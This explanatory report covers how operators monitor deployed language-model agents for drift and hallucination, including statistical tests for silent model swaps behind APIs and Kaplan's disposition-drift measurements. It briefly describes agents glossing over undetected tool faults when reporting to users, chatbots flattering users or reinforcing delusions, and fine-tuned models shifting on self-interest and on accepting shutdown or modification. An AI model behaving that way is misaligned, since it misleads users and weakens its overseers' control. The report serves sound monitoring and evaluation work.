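# Drift and hallucination monitoring for deployed language-model agents: what detection methods catch and what they miss

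## What do drift and hallucination mean in a deployed system?

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Companies build these models into agents, programs in which the model also calls tools, such as a document search or a bookings database, and acts on the results. Once an agent serves real customers, its operator needs a way to tell whether it still works. Drift and hallucination are two kinds of failure that are easy to miss. Drift is a change over time in how a deployed system behaves, whatever the cause. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on.

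An agent that answers airline customers' questions about fares and refunds may hallucinate. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare retroactively, under a policy that did not exist, and a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable. Bajaj (2026) points out in *Evaluation Blindness* that no component checked the chatbot's claims against the airline's policies before the passenger read them. The agent may also drift. It could quote the baggage rules correctly for months, then tend to leave out the exceptions after the company that supplies the model swaps in a cheaper version, even though the airline's own code has not changed.

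The usual dashboards would show neither failure. They track uptime, latency (how long a reply takes) and error codes, and in both cases the reply arrives on time with the code 200, which web servers use for success. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, call such failures silent, and call those that produce an error or a crash loud. They ran into a silent one while stress-testing a gateway, the software that passes requests between applications and model providers. Two processes serving the same conversation each read the history, added a turn, called the model and wrote the history back, and the second overwrote what the first had written. Turns vanished from the conversation and the replies got worse, but every request still returned 200. Pandey and Singh noticed only because they happened to be measuring how well the model kept to its persona.

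*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes operational monitoring from functionality monitoring. Operational monitoring checks whether the service runs consistently, while functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended. Monitoring for drift and hallucination is mostly functionality monitoring, and perfect operational results are little evidence that the system still works as intended.

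It is hard to say how common silent failures are. Bajaj classed 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, but incidents that reach a court or a newspaper are not a random sample, and the set draws on the British Post Office's Horizon scandal, which involved accounting software from 1999. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) looks more closely at a single agent system in production, where people reading the output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. Unit tests discovered almost none, partly because any error a test caught never became a silent failure.

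An operator also can't count on an agent to notice when its tools fail. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents detected three kinds of tool fault at nearly the same rate, and all three produced an error message. When a fault produced no error message, the detection rate was 32 percentage points lower, and agents missed the fault in 41% of trials. In some of those trials, they glossed over the inconsistency in their report to the user. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes agents that stop before finishing a task, with no exception, error code or spike in latency.

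### Three sources of drift

Either the model or the software that serves it can change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways this happens. A provider may fine-tune the model (train it further), quantize it (store its weights, the numbers learned in training, at lower precision to save money), distil it into another model, or edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. A different graphics chip, a compiler optimization or a request routed to a misconfigured server can also alter the output. Providers often make such changes without notice.

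Users' inputs can change while the model stays the same. For example, an airline opens a new route, and its agent, which the builders tested on refund questions, now gets many questions about visas. The agent's share of good answers falls, and going back to last month's model would not help.

Behaviour can also decline within one long session, even when the model and user stay the same. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) built 100-turn dialogues in which a model had to track something that kept changing, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and answer at every turn. With the full conversation in view, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns. When the model instead received a short, verified summary of the current state, accuracy stayed 0.52 to 0.59 higher. The three models tested are small or old by late-2026 standards,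 so the size of the drop may not carry over to newer ones. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports a similar pattern in actual use, with drift in 160 of 449 sessions between older adults and a voice assistant. In five of the six session types, drift was rare at the start and most frequent in the later middle of the conversation.

Bajaj groups the same three causes under model drift, but only when the operator sees no explicit update to the model. That seems too narrow for monitoring, because customers get different answers whether or not the provider announced the upgrade.

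The three causes are easy to confuse. If customers start having longer conversations, their inputs have changed, but the operator sees more sessions going wrong near the end. A falling accuracy curve may also just mean that the questions got harder, which is why Şenol held difficulty fixed across the turns. A weekly chart of complaints doesn't separate these possibilities, even though their remedies have little in common.

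### False, unsupported, or merely unsure

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) separates factuality errors from faithfulness errors. A factuality error conflicts with facts about the world, such as when a model answers that the capital of Saudi Arabia is Jeddah. A faithfulness error departs from the material the model was given. For example, a model might read a passage about plastic harming marine life and, when asked what harm plastic does, answer that it disrupts recycling in cities.

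An answer can pass one test and fail the other. Alansari and Luqman describe a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The date is unsupported because the reference text does not mention it, but it may well be true. The reverse happens when the airline's agent faithfully quotes a refund policy that the company withdrew last month. A checker that compares answers with documents will flag the manuscript date and pass the withdrawn policy.

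The survey also counts failures to follow instructions as faithfulness errors, such as writing a full paragraph when the user asked for one sentence. This is a defect, but a hallucination monitor need not detect it because it isn't a false or unsupported statement.

Uncertainty is different from hallucination. A confident wrong answer misleads the customer and gives them no sign that they should ask elsewhere. An agent that replies "I don't know whether that fare is refundable" doesn't help the customer much, but it doesn't mislead them, and they know to ask elsewhere.

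Researchers mostly agree with this distinction and mostly do not apply it. In October 2026, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. They found four definitions in use:

- 35% of the papers define hallucination as a confident or plausible error.
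- 40% count any factual error, however tentative the wording.
- 21% mean output unfaithful to a supplied source.
- 4% mean output that contradicts itself.

Only 23% of the papers treat detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. That figure includes papers that acknowledge the difference without acting on it, but excludes papers that use either of the last two definitions. Including those raises the share to 27%. In the audit's paper-by-paper listing, 15 of the 91 papers both define hallucination as confident error and separate it from uncertainty. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers; 23 said that the two should be distinguished, and 4 said that their own work had done so.

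Uncertainty is a reasonable clue to error, but if a test set scores every wrong or missing answer alike, a detector can do well by flagging replies that already admit doubt. Kim and colleagues found signs of this in seven uncertainty-based detectors, which gave admissions of doubt an average hallucination score of 0.61, compared with 0.54 and 0.43 for two kinds of confident error. The detectors varied considerably, so the exact ordering is uncertain, but an operator buying a detector for confident errors should ask which of these three kinds of reply its test results cover.

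### Token probabilities and temperature

Many monitors rely on how a model picks its words. The model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If zᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that the user can often choose. The software then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, which is what sampling means, and the process repeats.

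Suppose the airline's agent has written "You must cancel within" and the next token could be "24" with a logit of 2, "48" with a logit of 1, or "72" with a logit of 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, they are about 87%, 12% and 2%. As the temperature approaches zero, the agent picks the top token almost every time. But if two tokens tie for the highest logit, it still picks each about half the time, however low the temperature.

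Software usually reports the natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities. A token with a probability of 100% has a log-probability of 0, and one at 67% has about −0.4. The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

An unchanged model can answer the same question differently on different days, so a single changed answer is poor evidence of drift. A token's probability is how likely the model is to produce that token, not how likely the sentence is to be true. A model that has learned the wrong deadline may assign 99% probability to the wrong number, and some such errors recur every time someone asks.

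### What a monitor can see

A monitor is a procedure that scores live outputs, or the answers to regular test queries, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. What it can compute depends on its access to the model. Black-box access provides only the output text. Grey-box access adds token probabilities. White-box access adds the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes as it processes a text. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has white-box access. A customer who sends requests to a provider's model through a commercial API has grey-box or black-box access, and often only black-box, because only a fraction of public endpoints return token probabilities, as Chauvin and colleagues note.

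Even an API that offers log-probabilities may return only a few per token. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study from the bank BNY, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) requested the five most likely candidates for each token, but for GPT-5.4 the API returned only one. They call their methods "black-box", but Chauvin and colleagues would call them grey-box because they read log-probabilities. Anyone comparing detectors therefore has to check what access each one needs.

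### From a score to an alarm

A score becomes useful once someone sets a threshold for raising an alarm. Şenol shows one careful way to do this. The monitor averages a quality score over the last 20 turns, so that one odd reply does not set it off. Şenol then chooses the threshold using only stationary sessions, in which nothing has changed, and picks the most sensitive one that keeps the share of these sessions with any alarm at or below a chosen cap.

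The cap on false alarms needs to cover whole sessions because the chance of a false alarm grows with each turn. A monitor with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm at every turn would raise at least one in more than 99% of sound 100-turn sessions.

This procedure needs a period when the system was known to be sound and a way to confirm that it was, but either may be unavailable. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how to establish baselines and thresholds, and Rao and colleagues list the lack of good reference answers as a separate barrier. Correct labels for live traffic tend to arrive late, cost a lot or never arrive.

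Wherever the threshold sits, four numbers describe the result. Suppose a detector reads 1,000 of the airline agent's answers, of which 50 are false.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real failures that the detector flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-alarm rate, which many papers call the false-positive rate, is the share of sound cases that it wrongly flags, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. A reviewer who checks every alarm will therefore find nothing wrong in about seven out of ten, and that proportion rises as false answers become rarer.

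Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector scores a random failure above a random sound case, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two false answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the false answer scores higher in five of the six pairs of one false and one sound answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Real results can be much lower. In tests by Pawar and colleagues on answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the best method for each dataset averaged about 0.64.

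The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including many that no operator would choose. Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different recall at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which may be the most a small review team can handle. Pawar and colleagues therefore also report recall at fixed false-alarm rates between 1% and 15%.

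## How can a user tell that the model behind an API has changed?

The airline's agent calls a model by name, but the provider can change what runs under that name without changing the name itself, and the airline can detect the change only from the replies.

Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model is unchanged, and the alternative is that it has changed. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the question in terms of probabilities. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the reference model answers prompt x with text y, and let Q(y | x) be the same probability for the API under test. Over the prompts in the test,

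H₀: P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every x and y

H₁: P(y | x) ≠ Q(y | x) for at least one x and y

The user samples answers from both and measures how far apart the two samples are. If an unchanged model would produce a gap at least that large by chance in fewer than, say, 5% of tests, the user rejects H₀, the hypothesis that the model hasn't changed. That 5% is the test's false-alarm rate, and its recall is usually called power.

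The right reference answers depend on what the user wants to know. A customer who suspects a reseller of passing off a cheap model as an expensive one needs answers from a trusted copy of the expensive model. An operator watching for drift can save the API's own answers and compare later ones with them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats these as separate questions because the behavior of an endpoint (one model as served by one provider) can change while the provider still considers it the same model.

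A user can't detect a change by comparing one old answer with one new answer, because an unchanged model's answers also vary. In the earlier example of the cancellation deadline, two draws at temperature 1 disagree about 49% of the time, and two whole paragraphs almost always differ somewhere. APIs still give varying answers at temperature zero, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines. The post's main explanation, which the developer Willison quotes, is server load. A server processes requests in batches, the batch size depends on how many other customers are active, and the arithmetic comes out slightly differently at different batch sizes. This serving noise slightly changes the logits even when the model is the same, so a monitor that ignores it will raise false alarms.

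### Benchmarks and whole answers

The most familiar check is to re-run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and see whether the score changes. The result is easy to interpret because a lower score means more wrong answers. But a model can change substantially and keep the same score, and Gao and colleagues point out that short-answer benchmarks cover little of what customers ask. Frequent re-runs are also expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

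Model equality testing, the method of Gao and colleagues, needs no answer key. It compares answers position by position and counts how many tokens match. If the model is unchanged, a new answer should match an old one about as well as two old answers match each other. The test statistic is

D = (average match between two old answers) + (average match between two new answers) − 2 × (average match between an old and a new answer)

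D is close to zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as the new answers differ more from the old ones. To find out how large D can get by chance, the user can repeatedly shuffle the old and new answers together, split them at random and recompute D.

In simulations with 25 prompts and 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text), at a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. Gao and colleagues also audited 31 commercial endpoints that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged 11 endpoints, although they counted both 32-bit and 16-bit weights as legitimate.

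A single missing character can distort position-by-position matching. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that Hugging Face's API left out the space at the start of each answer, shifting every later character. Model equality testing flagged the endpoint in every trial before they restored the space and in 21% of trials afterward.

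The rank-based uniformity test sends each question to the API only once. The auditor also runs a trusted copy of the model and has it answer each question 100 times. The trusted copy ranks possible next tokens by likelihood, and each answer's score reflects how far down that ranking its tokens tend to fall. The auditor then finds where the API answer's score falls among the 100 local scores. If the models are the same, it is equally likely to fall anywhere, so over 100 questions the positions should spread evenly from lowest to highest. The standard Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven they are.

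The questions are ordinary and none repeats, so a dishonest provider can't easily recognise the audit and route it to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues measured their test's statistical power as the share of swapped requests varied from none to all. Against 4-bit versions of three models, its average power was between 0.39 and 0.64, higher than that of model equality testing in each case, though only slightly for Llama. Against 8-bit versions of Gemma and Mistral, its average power was 0.05, the same as guessing with a 5% false-alarm rate.

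Honest providers also differ in settings that they seldom document, such as the default temperature, penalties for repeating words, and system prompts. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies recalibrated both tests so that none of these settings would count as a swap. With 200 requests, neither test then detected a provider that answered 10% of them with a different model. TokenRhythm's alternative scores how improbable each answer is under a trusted copy of the model, fits one temperature to the whole batch to account for the provider's settings, and counts the answers whose scores are still extreme. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints, and it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It never detected the substitution in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, running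 on the developer's own platform.

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need the model's weights. An airline that rents a closed model can't run either, so it has to either save old answers for model equality testing or look at much smaller pieces of output.

### Tracking log-probabilities

If the API returns log-probabilities, one token is enough. The monitor of Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sends the letter "x", asks for a single token, and records the log-probabilities of the top candidates. It repeats this to build up a sample, does the same later, and computes

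S = (1/n) Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the average log-probabilities of candidate i in the earlier and later samples, and n is the number of candidates. Shuffling the requests between the two samples again shows how large S gets by luck. Serving noise is present in both samples, so the shuffled values already include it.

Fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all of a model's weights, so they also shift the probabilities a little on unrelated prompts. That is why the prompt "x" can reveal a change made for, say, customer-service conversations. The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Only 23% of reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned them. Providers can also unintentionally make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter.

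### Why a tie reveals small changes

Border input tracking, or B3IT, also reads a single token but doesn't need log-probabilities. It uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the model's top choice for the first output token.

Suppose two tokens have equal logits, so each appears half the time. A small change to the weights then raises one of the logits by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, and a user would need hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At temperature 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, and the other token almost never appears. If one token's logit had already been a full point higher, that token would appear almost every time at low temperature, both before and after the change.

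Chauvin and colleagues proved a general version of this in their 2026 study of change detection. With only two tokens in play, their signal-to-noise formula comes down to

SNR² = p(1 − p) × (g / T)²

where p is the probability of one of the tokens, g is how far the change moves the gap between the two logits, and T is the temperature. In a tie, p(1 − p) is ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. Without a tie, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than 1/T² grows, and the ratio falls to zero.

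Exact ties between logits are common in practice, even though logits can take so many values that ties should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and serving noise. The noise that causes trouble for other monitors therefore probably helps make this one possible.

The procedure is as follows:

1. Send many very short prompts at temperature zero, each of them three times.
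2. Keep five prompts that returned more than one first token. These are the border inputs.
3. Send each of the five another 50 times and record how often each token appears. This is the reference.
4. At every later check, send each of the five three times.
5. For each prompt, add up the differences between the old and new token frequencies and halve the total. The result, called the total variation distance, runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no token in common).
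6. Average the five distances and raise an alarm if the average passes a threshold.

Steps 5 and 6 are needed because simply raising an alarm whenever a token from the reference fails to appear would cause too many false alarms. With two tied tokens and three samples, an unchanged model produces the same token all three times with probability 2 × (½)³, or 25%. One prompt would therefore give a false alarm in 25% of checks, and with five prompts, at least one would do so in 76% of checks.

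Averaging the distance over five prompts prevents most false alarms. When two tokens are equally likely, three new samples from an unchanged model split two to one in three-quarters of checks, giving a distance of 1/6, and all match in the remaining quarter, giving 1/2. The average is 0.25, whereas a model that has settled on one of the two tokens gives 0.5 every time. An unchanged model would reach 0.5 on all five prompts in about one check in 1,000 (0.25⁵). With hourly checks, that would still happen eight or nine times a year, so it makes sense to wait until the distance has stayed high over several checks before concluding that the model has changed.

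### Results on known changes

To compare detection methods on models that have changed by a known amount, Chauvin and colleagues built the TinyChange benchmark as part of their work on log-probabilities. It produces 58 altered versions of a model. Some are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one example per step. Others have a fraction of their weights removed or random noise added to their weights. The first test used five models with up to 8 billion parameters. The costs below assume hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices.

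| Method | Access | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark re-run (100 algebra questions) | Black-box | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Black-box | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log-probability tracking | Grey-box | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The confidence intervals for the accuracy of the benchmark and of log-probability tracking overlap, so the evidence for a difference in cost is much stronger than the evidence for a difference in accuracy. All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning and changes the model far less.

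Chauvin and colleagues later tested B3IT on an extended version with nine models and even smaller changes. At $2.2 a year it had an AUROC of 0.9. The next-best black-box method at that cost, model equality testing at temperature zero, had 0.61, and it needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. For models that had undergone a single step of fine-tuning, B3IT's AUROC was 0.87. Log-probability tracking did slightly better overall. (The $2.2 and the $0.14 in the table are not quite comparable, since $0.14 pays for one request an hour and $2.2 for fifteen.)

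These results are impressive for fifteen tokens of output, but they don't show how well B3IT would work in production. A monitor that runs hourly, or 8,760 times a year, needs a false-alarm rate far below 1%, and an AUROC of 0.9 doesn't show how many changes it would still catch at that rate. The tested models were also small, with at most 9 billion parameters. The tests simulated serving noise by mixing the prompts with other traffic, whereas a commercial API may also send successive requests to different hardware.

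### Results on live APIs

Chauvin and colleagues tracked the log-probabilities of 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. They reported a change only when S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of which affected open-weight models. They wrote to some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, while Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

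The B3IT trial checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. Chauvin and colleagues counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Chance alone is very unlikely to produce that pattern. The threshold may be too strict, because a change that only broke five even ties would produce an average distance of almost exactly 0.5.

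A provider's changelog directly confirmed one of the eight detected changes. On January 29, 2026, Together AI began automatically redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a newer model with twice as many parameters. Two other changes involved a DeepSeek model on other providers, days after Together had redirected the same model, so those providers may have made a similar swap.

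The confirmed case is good evidence that B3IT works on a real API, but it doesn't show that B3IT can detect subtle changes on one. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter one is a large change, and any method in this section would probably have caught it. The other seven cases may be model changes or something else that altered the output for days.

### What the tests miss

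B3IT fails if it finds no border inputs. This happened on 22% of 131 endpoints, after as many as 2,000 candidate prompts each. In the search that preceded the live trial, it found none on 40 of 93 endpoints. The host seems to matter as well as the model, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 yielded 50 border inputs through Anthropic's API and none through Amazon Bedrock. All 131 endpoints were cheap, so the 22% may not hold for the expensive models that many companies use.

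Models that reason before they answer are harder to monitor. If the API shows the reasoning, B3IT can use its first token, though the customer may have to pay for hundreds of reasoning tokens per check. B3IT doesn't work when the API hides the reasoning, as Amazon Bedrock did for two of OpenAI's open-weight models, because the customer can't see the first token the model produced.

A change that affects only some requests is also easy to miss. For example, Anthropic's 2025 serving bugs affected 16% of requests to one Claude model at their peak. If a tenth of requests go to a different model, one or two of B3IT's fifteen samples will come from it, which is too few to move the average much. API-TAIL is designed to detect such partial changes, but only for open-weight models.

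No one knows the false-alarm rate on live APIs, because providers don't publish a full record of what they changed and when. An operator can roughly estimate this rate with a null test, which compares two samples from a model known to be unchanged, such as an open-weight model on the operator's own servers. But those servers won't have the same noise as a busy commercial API. The uncertainty matters most when an alarm leads to an accusation. *KBF* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing resellers, treats a low false-alarm rate as essential because a false alarm can implicate an honest business.

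A test that raises no alarm doesn't prove that the model is unchanged. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used model equality testing to audit unofficial resellers and found that answers from some resellers' "GPT-5" and other models differed statistically from those of the official models. It cautions that the endpoints that passed did so only on the questions in the test.

Finally, the airline can't tell from an alarm whether its customers are worse off. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that turns tokens into text. B3IT can react to a single step of fine-tuning that no customer would notice. Even the distance in model equality testing, which uses whole answers, was only a moderate guide to quality. Gao and colleagues found that it explained about 39% of the variation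 in accuracy differences on a set of programming problems. After an alarm, the operator therefore still has to measure how far the agent's behaviour has shifted on the questions its customers ask.

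## How can one tell that behaviour has shifted, and by how much?

The simplest way to measure a shift in behaviour is to ask the old and new versions of a model the same questions and compare the scores. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did this in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), using the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without edits fell from 52% to 10%.

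Neither drop is good evidence that GPT-4 had become less capable. The June version added formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. After Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, 70% of the June programs passed their tests, up from 52% in March. The prime-number result is harder to interpret. The first version of the paper tested only primes. A critique, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, also tested 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 mostly gave the same answer whatever the number, almost always "prime" in March and almost always "composite" in June. A later version of the paper includes composites and still finds the drop. The results may differ because many of the paper's composites were easy to spot, being even or ending in 5, whereas the critique left out composites with small factors.

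Knowing this would not help the airline. If its software accepts only a bare booking code and the model starts adding formatting, the agent breaks, however capable the model is.

Chen and colleagues also checked how much an unchanged model's answers vary. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey changed. When they ran each version twice, the answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Most of the 27% was therefore a real change between versions.

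Chen and colleagues compared dated versions that OpenAI offered at the same time. Behaviour can also shift under a single API name, as Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found with ChatGPT-5 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*. They used 14 opening prompts about conspiracies, delusions and pseudo-science. Another model played the user for 20 turns, and GPT-5 graded the replies. An earlier benchmark, in mid-August 2025, had found about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, as positive behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In early October, positive behaviour was ahead by a similar factor. ChatGPT-4o's results barely changed over the same period, so the grader and the simulated user probably didn't cause the reversal.

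### Measuring smaller shifts

A tenfold reversal is obvious without much statistics, but most shifts are smaller. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) calculates that a study would need about 4,000 independent replies from each version of a model to reliably detect a rise in its rate of harmful answers from 0.4% to 0.9%. Many studies use far fewer and don't report how large a change they could have missed.

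Kaplan's method compares two versions of a model as follows:

1. Write questions that each test one tendency. One set of 30 tests self-interest, meaning whether the model turns down money, access or influence that its task doesn't require. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified. Each question has six paraphrases. A third set contains 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, without paraphrases.
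2. Ask both versions every paraphrase twice, preferably on the same server.
3. Have another language model sort the replies into categories. Only one category counts as aligned, meaning that the model behaves as it should. On self-interest, a reply that hedges counts as not aligned.
4. Pair each answer with the other version's answer to the same paraphrase, and average the differences. The result is the drift, in percentage points.
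5. Calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly drawing a random set of the questions, with all their paraphrases, and recomputing the drift.

Pairing matters because every version answers some questions badly, and that variation is unrelated to drift. Step 5 keeps the six paraphrases together because a model tends to answer them alike, so treating them as independent would make the result look more precise than it is. In Kaplan's data, the similarity between paraphrases increased the variance of a comparison up to threefold.

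Each version answers everything twice, so comparing its two sets of answers also provides a null test. Kaplan ran this test on 40 model configurations. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 2 of them on self-interest, the number expected by chance, in 1 on accepting oversight, and in none on harmful requests. Two samples from the same configuration typically differed by about 3 points on self-interest, so a gap of that size between two single runs is little evidence of a shift.

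A test that always found no difference would also pass the null test. Kaplan therefore created drift of known strength by fine-tuning two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions. Kaplan varied the share of subtly harmful answers in the training data from 0% to 100% and kept everything else the same. Earlier research found that narrow training of this kind can cause bad behaviour on unrelated questions.

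The baseline was the model trained only on correct answers, because fine-tuning can itself change behaviour. For example, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points after training on correct medical advice. Compared with this baseline, training entirely on harmful data lowered Qwen's share of aligned answers on self-interest by 12 points (interval 8 to 17), so the method does detect real drift.

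### The smallest shift a test can detect

The minimum detectable drift is the smallest true change that a test would detect with a stated probability, here 80%. It depends on the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in the measured difference:

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the measured difference has to exceed 1.96 standard errors to count as drift. If the true drift were exactly that large, random error would push the measurement below the threshold half the time. The true drift has to be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

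The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions. A test that can detect a drift of 8 points with 30 questions needs 120 to detect a drift of 4. Extra paraphrases of the same question help less because their answers are so similar.

With 30 questions on self-interest, Kaplan could detect a drift as small as about 3 points in Qwen when it reasoned before answering. The minimum was between 6.5 and 11 points for Llama and for Qwen with reasoning off, largely because they answered less consistently. If a model gives the aligned answer with probability p, the variance of a single answer is p(1 − p). This variance was 0.05 for Qwen with reasoning on, which was aligned about 95% of the time, and 0.23 for Llama, which was aligned about 63% of the time. For harmful requests, with only 35 questions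 and no paraphrases, the minimum detectable drift was between 11 and 23 points. An operator who cares most about harmful requests would need a much larger set of questions.

A better scoring model would barely help, because the scoring model accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in the comparisons. Most of the rest came from the tested models' own randomness.

The same calculation also gives the size of drift that a "no change" result can rule out. Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. The range was ±2.9 points for Qwen with reasoning on, after training on 75% harmful data, and ±8.6 points for Llama after training on correct advice. Neither comparison detected drift, but only the Qwen result rules out a drift of 5 points.

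Averaging over many kinds of question can hide a large shift in one of them. In Kaplan's preliminary run, self-interest worsened by about 18 points, while the overall score across seven tendencies fell by 2.6, which was within the noise. Output quality can also fall unevenly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used an earlier form of the method to study ways of running Qwen2.5-7B with fewer computing resources. Storing the model's weights at 4 bits made no measurable difference on a seven-point scale. At 3 bits, the score fell by 0.5 points on English prose, 0.9 on Chinese and 1.1 on multi-step maths problems. An operator who tested only in English would underestimate the effect on Chinese-speaking customers.

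### Reasoning can hide drift

Qwen3.5-9B can write out its reasoning before it answers, and an operator can turn this off to save time and money. Kaplan tested the same fine-tuned models both ways. The table shows the percentage-point change in aligned answers on self-interest, compared with training on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training data | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
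| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama (no reasoning phase) | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

After training on 75% harmful data, the model's behaviour drifted by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and by 30.4 points with reasoning off. The same model gave harmful advice on 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

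A little reasoning was enough to hide most of the drift. In a separate run, the 75% model drifted by 20.9 points with no reasoning and by 4.7 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though that limit usually cut the reasoning short. Kaplan also tried replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence. In that run, the model drifted by about 15 points with this filler and 23 points with nothing before the answer, but the evidence that filler reduces drift at all is weak.

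It isn't clear why this happens. The medical training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers when it doesn't reason first. Reasoning may also bring back the behaviour that the developer's original safety training instilled. Part of the effect arises because reasoning pushes every version towards 100% aligned, which leaves less room for differences to show, but that can't account for 30 points. Kaplan found that the model reasoned its way to a bad position and then gave a good answer in fewer than 2% of replies, so that doesn't explain the effect either.

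An operator should therefore test the agent with the reasoning setting that customers get, and test again before changing that setting. Suppose the airline approves a fine-tuned model with reasoning on and later switches reasoning off to cut costs. In Kaplan's 75% case, the share of aligned answers would drop from about 95% to about 57%. A test for changed weights would not detect this drop, because the weights would be the same.

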